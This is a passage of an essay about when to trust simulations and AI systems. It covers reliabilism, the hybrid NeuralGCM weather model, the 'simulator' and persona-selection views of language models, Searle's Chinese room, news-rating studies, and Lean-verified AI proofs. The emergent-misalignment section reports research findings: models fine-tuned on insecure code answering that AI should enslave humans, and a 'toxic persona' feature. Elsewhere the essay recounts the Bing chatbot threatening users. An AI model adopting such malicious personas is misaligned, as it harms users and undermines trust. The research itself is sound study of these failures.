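Large simulations and large networks both have too many steps for a person to check. Boge and Grünke replied that physicists can test a simulation piece by piece. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, think people should stop looking inside the computation for what justifies believing its results. Even someone with access to every step would not live long enough to check them all, so if justified belief required such a check, hardly anyone would be justified in believing a simulation's results.

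Their alternative, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of knowledge by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Durán and Formanek argue that a person is similarly justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The person does not have to follow the computation but does need grounds for calling the simulation reliable, and they describe four.

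Verification and validation are the strongest, since they rest on mathematics and measurement.

Robustness analysis checks whether models built in different ways give the same result. Marco Ajelli and colleagues simulated an epidemic in Italy twice, once by following individual people and once by following the flow of travelers between regions. The two simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The regional one infected a 5 to 10% larger share of the population because it assumed that people within a region mix evenly. Someone with only these two simulations could therefore be fairly confident about when the epidemic would peak and less confident about its size.

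A technique's history of success and failure in earlier projects counts too, because modelers reuse techniques. Expert knowledge is usually the weakest ground because experts can be idiosyncratic. Durán and Formanek think it matters more in climate science, where scarce data make validation difficult.

Each of these grounds must itself be reliable. If a faulty random-number generator sets up the starting board in Schelling's segregation model, nobody should trust the result, even if the rest of the program is good. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

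The argument doesn't depend on a person having written the rules, and Durán later extended it to machine learning. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) lists three groups of indicators from that later work: the technical quality of the algorithm's design and upkeep, its connection to scientific theory or expert assessment, and the social process by which different communities come to accept it. The last seems doubtful unless the other two support it, since communities have accepted many bad methods. *Beyond transparency* (2025) contrasts this approach with attempts to justify results by looking inside the algorithm. For a program that labels suspects as criminals or non-criminals, Durán argues that transparency would justify believing the label, whereas under reliabilism the program would count as unreliable.

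Durán and Formanek themselves raise the objection that a method with a good record in one field can bring errors into another. They reply that modelers eventually stop changing a simulation and settle on a stable version. This helps people judge that version on its own record, but it doesn't help much when someone uses it in new conditions.

Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, address the problem more directly. They discuss Kawamleh's example of the cloud network that failed at 4 degrees of warming, and concede that computational reliabilism doesn't specify the range of cases for which a model is reliable. People have to work that out for each application. The range can be wide even without much theory. One explanation they cite for AlphaFold 2's success is that scientists already had an essentially complete library of the shapes that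 single protein domains take, so very few new cases were unlike the training data.

The concession partly supports the opposing view, since the reason for trusting a model beyond its tested range will often have to come from theory. Coveney and Highfield (2020), in *When We Can Trust Computers (and When We Can't)*, accordingly have the most confidence in computation where the science is simple and its theory is firm, and they think faith in data without theory is badly misplaced.

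### NeuralGCM, a hybrid model

A program is hardest to classify when it is plainly both a simulation and an AI system. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes NeuralGCM, which was built at Google to forecast weather and simulate climate. Conventional models use a dynamical core to solve the equations for the large-scale movement of air and heat, and parameterizations to handle the rest. NeuralGCM keeps the core and replaces the parameterizations with a neural network.

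The core solves what meteorologists call the primitive equations. These combine the laws of motion for a fluid on a rotating planet, the conservation of mass, the thermodynamics of an ideal gas, and the assumption that the pressure at any height supports the weight of the air above. They track seven quantities: two that describe the wind, plus temperature, surface pressure, water vapor, cloud ice and cloud water. The network looks at one vertical column of air at a time and estimates how clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale motion are changing it. Kochkov and colleagues write the whole model as

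∂X/∂t = Φ(X) + Ψ(X)

where X is the state of the atmosphere, Φ is the rate of change according to the primitive equations, and Ψ is the network's addition. The program adds the two, moves the atmosphere forward by a small step, and repeats. Ψ also makes up for numerical errors in the core, so it does some of the work that artificial viscosity does in older simulations. Two more networks make small corrections when weather data enter the model and when forecasts leave it.

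Rasp and colleagues trained their cloud network separately, but Kochkov and colleagues trained theirs inside the running simulation. They wrote the core so that a computer can calculate how a tiny change in any of the network's parameters would alter the forecast hundreds of steps later. The training program can therefore trace a forecast's error back through those steps to the network. Training begins with six-hour forecasts and gradually extends them to up to five days, because the model is at first too inaccurate for longer ones. The record of past weather comes from ERA5, a reconstruction by the European weather center that combines observations with a physics-based simulation. Some of the theory in that simulation therefore reaches the network through its data, much as Termine and colleagues describe.

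| Model | Lines of core code | Large-scale winds | Clouds and other small-scale effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weather service's FV3 | 376,578 | Written equations | Written formulas, partly tuned |
| NeuralGCM | 20,136 | Written equations | Neural network |
| GraphCast | 5,417 | Neural network | Same neural network |

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, learns everything from past weather. Line counts suggest that much of a conventional model lies outside the fundamental equations. In FV3, parameterizations make up 89% of the lines of code and the dynamical core makes up 11%.

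Whether NeuralGCM is a simulation or an AI system depends on which of its results is in question. Written equations mostly determine its prediction of where the wind will carry a mass of moist air, while its neural network mostly determines how much of that moisture it predicts will fall as rain. This version gives only the difference between rain and evaporation, not the amount of each. The definitions of simulation do not settle the question, because the program solves equations step by step, as the narrow definition requires, but one term in those equations is a network that nobody can write out as a law of physics.

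It also has weaknesses of both simulations and AI systems. The model became unstable before the end in 15 of 37 attempts to simulate forty years. With the sea 4 degrees warmer, its response differed from what climate scientists expect, even though the equations in its core were still correct. Rasp and colleagues' model had failed in a similar way.

Later work makes the line even harder to draw. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) describes a version of NeuralGCM trained partly on satellite measurements of rain. Its developers trained several copies from different random starting points and kept the most stable one. They also suggest replacing the network with handwritten cloud formulas and tuning those with the same training method. Most people would call the result a conventional simulation, even though its parameters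 would come from the procedure that trains neural networks. In *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity*, Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2025) call NeuralGCM a hybrid.

### What to check in place of the label

On this view, anyone deciding whether to trust an output should first find out which part of the program produced it and where that part's numbers came from. The Hamburg model's estimate of future warming depends heavily on its cloud parameters, which the team chose partly to match the past.

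A user can next check whether the evidence for the model is independent of the fitting. Kochkov and colleagues kept the weather of 2020 out of NeuralGCM's training, so its forecasts for that year are a real test. The Hamburg model is the more traditional simulation, but its match with twentieth-century warming is not independent of its fitting. A user can also check whether versions with different tuning, or different random starting points, give the same answer. If they don't, the data are not enough to determine the answer, and a single run will make the result look more certain than it is.

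Outsiders can make these checks only if developers publish enough. Coveney and Highfield describe a study of 402 papers whose results depended on computer code. The investigators could obtain and build the code within half an hour for only a third of the papers.

Finally, how much to trust a model depends partly on how closely its intended use matches the conditions in which it was fitted and tested. By this standard, a network's prediction of the shape of an ordinary single protein domain may deserve more trust than a physics-based climate model's estimate of cloud changes in a much warmer world.

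## The view that a language model is a simulator

A language model's rules were learned from data rather than written by a person, like the straight line through four thermometer readings. Some researchers still call it a simulator because it runs like the cooling program, producing its output by applying the same rule to a state again and again.

### The generating loop

In the coffee simulation, the state is a temperature, and the rule reduces the difference between the coffee's temperature and the room's by 10%. In a language model, the state is the text so far, which the program splits into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks). The network calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A few lines of ordinary code then pick one at random according to those probabilities and add it to the end of the text. The program repeats these steps with the longer text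 until it stops.

For a text of n tokens, the network computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next token given the ones before it. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over the N predictions in the training text:

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

Here P is the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 adds 0 to the sum, 1/2 adds 1, and 1/4 adds 2.

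Suppose the whole training text is four sentences: "the coffee is hot" twice, "the coffee is cold" and "the tea is cold". We can find the best next-word probabilities by counting.

| Text so far | Next word and its probability |
|---|---|
| the | coffee 3/4, tea 1/4 |
| the coffee | is 1 |
| the tea | is 1 |
| the coffee is | hot 2/3, cold 1/3 |
| the tea is | cold 1 |

Each sentence requires three predictions after its opening "the", twelve in all, and their average loss is 0.5. A model that gave "hot" and "cold" equal chances after "the coffee is" would have a loss of 0.52. If the loop starts from "the" and uses the probabilities in the table, it writes "the coffee is hot" half the time and each of the other two sentences a quarter of the time, the same proportions as in the training text.

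A real model has to generalize rather than count, because almost any long stretch of text is new. A network that has learned some similarity between coffee and tea might write "the tea is hot" even if that sentence appears nowhere in its data.

The random draws make each run different, as in a Monte Carlo simulation. A language model's steps also have no fixed length in time. A few tokens of a story can cover a second or a century, whereas each pass through the cooling rule represents one minute.

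### Simulator and simulacrum

The simulator view is best known from a 2022 essay by a writer who uses the name janus. *Janus' Simulators*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the essay, recounts that the people who founded AI alignment in the early 2000s had no powerful AI systems to study, so they speculated about what might motivate one. One possibility was the agent, an AI with a built-in goal. janus argued that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, did not fit this or any other category theorists had proposed. The same network would write a villain's plan and the hero's plan to foil it, and nothing in its behavior suggested that it favored either.

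janus compared the network to a law of physics. The law applies to everything and has no aims, though some of the things that obey it, such as animals, do have aims. The network is the simulator, and whatever appears in the text it generates is a simulacrum. Simulacra are often characters, but a storm in a story is one too. In Conway's Game of Life, some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. It makes sense to ask where a glider is heading but not where the rule that governs the cells is heading.

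On this view, questions about beliefs and goals apply to the characters, not to the model that simulates them. A failed exam shows that the student hasn't mastered the course. It isn't a failure of the laws of physics, even though they governed how the student's pen moved. janus thought people were blaming the simulator for a character's failure whenever they tried one prompt and concluded that GPT-3 could not do something, since another prompt might have produced a character who could.

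In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) showed on a small scale how characters can arise from prediction alone. The experiment used an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believes one set of statements, the second believes another, and the third believes both sets, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels, and trained a small network to predict how they continued.

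Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. A simple formula applied to the network's internal activity halfway through an article could identify the author's type 98% of the time. Andreas also set that activity to its average for the first type, and the network then produced that type's statements 89% of the time. So the network had learned to represent the author's type, which its data never mentioned, and that representation affected what it wrote.

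The network as a whole does not hold the first author's beliefs or anyone else's, since it contradicts itself from one article to the next. Andreas concludes that only the individual agents a model represents in a given text have beliefs. Real language models represent these agents less neatly. GPT-3 once continued a sentence about never having eaten grilled cheese before a mother's death by saying that she used to make it all the time, which no author with consistent beliefs would write.

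*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies the idea to chatbots. A developer can build a basic chatbot by giving the network a script that introduces a helpful assistant, adding the user's words as the other part, and generating the assistant's next line. The most likely next line is what such a character would say, so the network plays the part. Because the conversation becomes part of the script, a user can change the role without meaning to. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told others it loved them. This behavior resembles two familiar characters in fiction, the rogue AI and the rejected lover.

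Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model, unlike an actor who usually chooses a role beforehand, keeps open every character who fits the conversation so far. They suggest a test based on the game of 20 questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it had not settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the test works only if the chatbot has nowhere to record its choice, and many current models write private notes before they reply.

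Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as "role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath the characters. However, they were writing about base models, which have had no post-training.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the view to today's AI assistants. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They propose that a network first learns from its training text to simulate many personas, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On their account, the network treats each post-training example as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

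To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the network starts with a 95% probability that the Assistant is helpful and a 5% probability that it is malicious, and that a helpful programmer would put a security hole in 1% of programs and a malicious one in 50%. One training example with a hole raises the probability of malice to 72%, and a second raises it to 99%. If the user had asked for the hole, perhaps for a class on computer security, both characters would be about equally likely to supply it, and the probability would stay at about 5%.

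Experiments have produced much the same pattern. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on the same questions. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the insecure code when the users' requests explicitly asked for it. The researchers did ten training runs with the insecure code and six for each control. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment and several new ones.

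The effect also appeared in a base model. That model answered every question with code, so the researchers embedded their questions in the code of a web application. In that format, it gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did. One would expect this if the personas come from the original training text and not from post-training.

Another result fits the theory less well. The models misbehaved more when a question's format resembled that of the training examples, for instance when the answer had to be a Python string. A malicious person would presumably be malicious in any format. Marks and colleagues can reply that post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants and that the context selects among them. This reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test.

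Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice. They then increased the activity of each of these features, one at a time, in the original model to see which ones made it misbehave.

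Wang and colleagues named the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotes from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed their misbehavior. Further training on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%.

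This is good evidence that the misbehavior depends on something the network had already learned about characters, since the behavior changed when researchers changed the feature directly. It is weaker evidence that a single villain character is responsible, because most of the other nine features with strong effects concerned sarcasm or fiction, and no feature alone reproduced the full pattern of misbehavior in any of the trained models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Amplifying a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

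Marks and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues that identified the "Assistant axis", a direction in a network's internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The Assistant lies at one extreme, close to helpful human professionals. When the researchers pushed the activity away from that extreme, models seemed to stop identifying as AI assistants. Emotional conversations could cause a similar drift. The same axis exists in the base versions of these models, so post-training did not create it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that base models encode emotion as well as their post-trained versions do.

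Some of the evidence comes from ordinary use. When someone asked Claude why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why post-training would reward such statements, but they make sense if the network builds its Assistant partly out of human characters.

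A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code mean well and don't know better, so if training on insecure code had left the model's ethics unchanged, supporters could have said that it had learned to play an inexperienced programmer. In the example with invented numbers, the prediction depends on how often each type of character would write such code, and nobody measured that beforehand. Someone defended the theory in a reply, pointing out that the security holes in the training data look deliberate. They also mentioned a cleaner case, in which researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying that the United States had 38 states.

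The reply is persuasive about the birds, since people who use those names are more likely to have lived then. But the commenter is still right on the main point, that surprising predictions made in advance would be worth more than explanations afterward. The theory can also easily explain mistakes that no human would make, such as calling 9.11 larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant, much as a novelist who is bad at arithmetic might give a mathematician character the wrong sum. This may well be right, but a theory is difficult to refute if it can attribute any odd behavior to poor portrayal.

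### What the simulation is a simulation of

Whether "simulator" is more than a metaphor depends on what counts as the target system. Under Humphreys's definition, a simulation has to represent its target's behavior correctly. If the target is text, a base model qualifies fairly well, because running it in a loop produces passages that closely resemble what people write. If the target is a particular person, the model qualifies only as far as its imitation is accurate, which someone would have to check against the person. If the target is an invented character, there is no actual behavior to check the imitation against.

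Alvarado's definition requires an abstraction that people designed or hypothesized to mimic another system, though the abstraction doesn't have to be accurate. Developers design networks to mimic text, but they don't design an abstraction of each smuggler or physicist who appears in it. The Assistant is different, because Anthropic has written a long description of the character it wants Claude to have. People designed that abstraction, but not to mimic any existing system.

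Both definitions therefore support calling a language model a simulator of text more readily than calling it a simulator of people or of the world. The model learns a law about which words follow which, and very different worlds can produce the same words. The three coffee sentences in the toy corpus could describe one cup at three moments as it cooled, or two hot cups and an iced one. A model trained on them would learn the same probabilities either way, so it could not be used to predict what happens to a cup after half an hour. Real training text narrows the possibilities much further, since it includes physics textbooks and many descriptions of coffee going cold. janus accepted that a passage of text still leaves most of the situation behind it open, and that several laws could fit the training data equally well but differ elsewhere.

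Post-training also makes the simulator less neutral than a law of physics. *ANIMASK* (2026) tested six language models playing characters from 40 books and scripts. The researchers stopped each story partway and let the characters continue on their own. At each of 3,846 decisions, they compared the character's choice with the model's choice when the persona was removed. In about three cases out of four, the model's default was something the character might do. Where the two differed, the default was to hold back when the character would have pressed on. The replayed stories were flatter and cooler than the originals and left their conflicts unresolved. Such a model is therefore likely to give too mild a prediction of how a hot-tempered person would behave.

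### Predicting text and writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the word "simulator". In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer only had to choose 53 and 59 and multiply them to get 3,127. A model that reads from left to right encounters 3,127 first and has to find the factors. If the primes are large enough, factoring their product is practically impossible, even though multiplying them is still easy.

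The same holds for less artificial text. When a scientific paper reports the results of an experiment, the network has to predict what the researchers only had to observe. A writer may spend days on a passage that the network has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. People also make mistakes, and the network is trained to predict which ones. Yudkowsky compares such a network to an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce that person's errors on stage. Her performance doesn't show that she is equally prone to error.

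The examples show that learning from human text does not by itself limit a model to human ability, because better prediction would still reduce the loss. Yudkowsky goes further, calling the training task harder than being a human and concluding that it would be surprising if the networks thought as humans do. Several commenters found this step invalid. One argued that being human has no upper limit of difficulty either, because a more intelligent person could always do it better. The same commenter thought Yudkowsky's argument established something only about the training task, not about the trained network. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that a human brain predicts the next sensation in the same sense that an AI predicts the next token.

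The dispute over the word "simulator" is partly about what it refers to. A comment on another copy of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* suggests that people use "GPT" for two things and that only one of them should be called a simulator. Shanahan and colleagues define the simulator as the network together with the loop that samples from it. The network alone outputs probabilities, so Yudkowsky can call it a predictor without contradicting janus, who calls the running program a simulator.

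Yudkowsky's examples show that the network's ability can't be inferred from the ability of its characters, though the simulator view might seem to invite that inference. janus had also rejected it, arguing that a better predictor can still portray a fool. A safety test of the Assistant alone may therefore underestimate what the same network could do as another character.

More recent critics accept much of the account but doubt that it will stay accurate. One commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* argued that the distinction between the Assistant and the network stops holding partway through AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop. By then, in the commenter's view, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, has made it quite different from a text predictor. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can select for traits such as helpfulness,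 but calls the theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves now and will behave later. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a network could have goals beyond those of its persona. They expect that much more post-training would make networks less like their base models, but they did not find that the theory predicted behavior less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

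## The view that language models only simulate knowledge

People who call a language model a simulator usually mean that it produces text by running a model of text. But simulating something can also mean imitating it without having it, as when someone simulates an illness. Many critics of chatbots think that language models simulate knowledge in this second sense. They argue that a chatbot's correct answer looks like one from somebody who knows, but that nothing in the program knows anything.

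### The simulated storm

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument for this view in a 1980 paper, *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle pointed out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them wet or a simulated fire to burn down the neighborhood. He argued that there is likewise no reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything.

Searle supported the comparison with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. The person finds the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe, and passes those back. If the rules are good enough, the people outside will think they are corresponding with a fluent speaker, but the person inside still understands no Chinese. A computer following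 the same rules does only what this person does, so Searle concluded that it would not understand Chinese either.

In later work Searle set the argument out as premises:

1. Programs handle symbols purely by their form.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.

It follows that running a program is not enough to have a mind. Most people accept the first premise as a description of digital computers, and few deny the second, so the dispute is mostly about the third, which the Chinese room is meant to support.

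In Searle's Chinese room argument, the replies from the room are already as good as a native speaker's, so a better language model would not have changed his mind. Searle accepted that machines could think, since he regarded the brain as a thinking machine. He denied only that a machine could think merely because it ran the right program.

The most common reply is that the person is only one part of the system. If anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the person, the book and the notes together, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorize the book and work outdoors, and would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Critics were not persuaded, because the same head might contain a second body of knowledge that the English speaker is unaware of.

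Daniel Dennett thought the story misleads people by making the rule book sound simple. Suppose the book were a network with 100 billion parameters, and the person had to do one multiplication per parameter for every token. At one multiplication a second, a single token would take about 3,000 years. It is hard to have reliable intuitions about what such a system understands.

Another reply is that Searle is right about the storm but not about every simulation. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a program that simulates addition really adds, and a person can really lose to a simulated chess player. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers proposed that a simulation of something is a real instance of it if the thing depends only on the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, not on what the parts are made of. Addition qualifies because people can add with fingers, beads or transistors,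 but wetness requires a liquid.

Whether knowing is more like wetness or more like addition depends partly on what people mean by it. Knowing the capital of Mongolia might just mean being able to give the right answer reliably and use it for other things, such as planning a trip, which would make it like addition. If knowing also requires a conscious belief, or some experience of the world that gives the word "Mongolia" its meaning, it may be closer to wetness. Searle's third premise implies that meaning is like wetness, but the Chinese room is unlikely to convince anyone who doesn't already agree, because someone who thinks that meaning lies in the pattern will say that the room understands Chinese.

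Searle's critics still need to consider what happens inside the program. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would pass any test of that length without thinking. Similarly, a printed table of sums gives correct answers but doesn't add. In practice, new cases can distinguish a program that adds from one that looks up stored answers. There are nearly 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, far more than any table could hold, so a program that gets randomly chosen pairs right must have some general method of adding.

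### Rating news outlets

The most cited recent evidence for the view comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), in which Loru, Nudo and colleagues asked six language models to label news websites as reliable or unreliable. They compared the models' labels with those of NewsGuard, whose experts rate outlets on editorial standards, transparency and accuracy. The final sample had 2,286 English-language sites, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 as reliable and 1,098 as unreliable. The models received the text of each site's homepage but no definition of "reliable".

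The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did less well on the reliable ones, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. A second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, covered 916 of the sites. The models' agreement with it often exceeded 90% for sites with high or low credibility, but they disagreed with it and with each other about those in the middle.

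Loru and colleagues suspect that the models got these results from word associations and general statistical expectations, without weighing evidence as an expert would. When asked for the keywords behind their ratings, the models listed words like "local news" and "evidence-based" for reliable sites, and "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable ones. Keywords that summarized a site's content were similar for both groups, so the models seemed to respond more to how outlets presented the news than to which topics they covered. The models also rated reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than reliable outlets in the center or on the left. Loru and colleagues think this is probably because extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, not because the models have a political preference.

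In another test, the models saw only the web address, and they did almost as well as when they had the homepage text they were meant to judge. Their score, where 1 is perfect, combines how many of the sites in a category a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns a site to that category. Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 without it, and GPT scored 0.79 with it and 0.77 without it.

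Finally, Loru and colleagues gave the same task to people and to AI agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 50 human participants were Italian speakers with no training in fact-checking, and each rated six Italian outlets. People and agents chose five criteria from a list of six, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The comparison covers 27 outlets. Both groups usually ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked disclosure of an outlet's owners and funding highly, while people often put it last. People cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

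Loru and colleagues warn of "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when people rely on an answer's plausibility instead of checking it. One of them writes in *Scientific American* that "where a human judges, a model correlates." *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that language models form no beliefs or models of the world.

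The experiment is good evidence that a model can agree with experts without having done what the experts did, and the web-address test is the best part of it. But it does not establish that language models only simulate knowledge. People can also rate a famous newspaper without opening it, because they know its reputation. The test shows that the models had information about the outlets before they saw the homepage, but not whether that information counts as knowledge.

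The keywords are weak evidence of how the models rated outlets because the models produced them on request, and a model's account of its rating may not describe what caused it. A better test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could put one outlet's homepage under another outlet's name, or remove only the politicians' names from a page, and see whether the rating changes. Loru and colleagues also didn't look inside the networks, unlike Wang and colleagues, who looked inside GPT-4o. Such work has sometimes found more than word associations, such as the author types in Andreas's small network.

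The comparison with people arguably counts against this view. The untrained participants relied more on style, and their ratings barely correlated with NewsGuard's. The agents identified every unreliable outlet, though they also rejected many reliable ones, and their use of ownership as a criterion is closer to what professional fact-checkers do. Loru and colleagues suggest that people put accuracy first because they deliberate, and that models do so because of patterns in their training. But the observed behavior was the same, so the experiment can't support two different explanations. The six models in the main test are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

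### Language models as cultural technologies

In 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* that large models are a cultural and social technology, like writing, print or libraries, that lets people use what others have learned. They think it is a mistake to see the models mainly as intelligent agents. The comparison suggests that a model, like a library, can contain a great deal of knowledge without knowing anything itself.

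They also compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which condense huge amounts of information into a form people can act on. A price reflects what thousands of buyers and sellers know, even though none of them knows all of it. A language model similarly condenses and reorganizes an enormous body of text. On this view, whether the model is intelligent is a less useful question than, for example, how it changes the relationship between people who produce information and people who distribute it.

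This position is less dismissive than talk of illusion, since the knowledge in a library is real and someone had to acquire it. It also explains why models are so useful on subjects that people have written a lot about. It has more trouble explaining results that nobody had written down, such as a new proof, because no library contains them. Farrell and colleagues could reply that a market also produces prices that nobody knew beforehand, so a technology can reorganize old knowledge into something new. That is reasonable, but it removes much of the contrast between such a technology and something that knows. If a system can work out new truths from old ones, we can't infer much about its limits from calling it a technology.

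### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is a good test case because a computer can check a proof without any information about who wrote it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the language mathematicians most often use for this. The user writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, then checks the proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow.

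Writing such proofs used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Mathematicians had already proved that theorem on paper, but AI has since found proofs that are new. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to *Hindustan Times' Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean because it was far too long for a person to check. A day later, the nonprofit that develops Lean reported "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

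Whether this proof is correct doesn't depend on whether Claude understands prime numbers. As with sums, an imitation of a proof that passes a sound checker is a proof. The checker's kernel handles symbols purely by their form, like the person in the Chinese room, and mathematicians trust it partly for that reason.

Lean's kernel rejects incorrect proofs, but the model still has to produce a correct one. This counts against one argument that models only simulate knowledge, which is that the model may just write plausible-looking mathematics while the kernel filters out the errors. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and there are ten plausible options at each step, only one of which works. There are then 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, too many for any computer to try. The model must be choosing steps far better than chance, and on an unsolved problem it can't be copying the answer. This doesn't show that the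 model has conscious understanding, which was Searle's subject, but it does show that something in the system serves many of the functions that mathematical knowledge serves in a person, and that "surface plausibility" is a poor description of it.

The checker's approval covers less than people sometimes assume. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

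for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed code but reject any proof of it. In other cases, a misstatement could be true and easy to prove, and Lean would certify the wrong theorem. Even when Lean verifies a proof, a person still has to do something like validation by checking that the formal statement means what it should.

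Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem can be a lot of work. AI has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the mathematician behind Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

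The checked proof may also differ from the one people read. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the *Hindustan Times*, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

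It is also unclear what the rest of us know once Lean has accepted a proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He thinks mathematicians fully know a result only when they have tried to doubt it and convinced themselves. For example, anyone who doubts that a straight line crosses a circle at most twice can try to picture a third crossing and soon see why there can't be one. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines of code. The worry about having the feeling of knowledge without the work of judgment seems to apply more to the readers of such a proof than to the proof itself.

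### Answers that a computer can't check

Most questions that people ask chatbots, such as the year a minor treaty was signed or the usual dose of a drug, have answers that no kernel can derive from axioms. Someone can look up the answer, but then the source justifies believing it, and people often ask a chatbot because they don't have a source to hand. In that case, it matters most whether the model declines to answer when it would probably be wrong.

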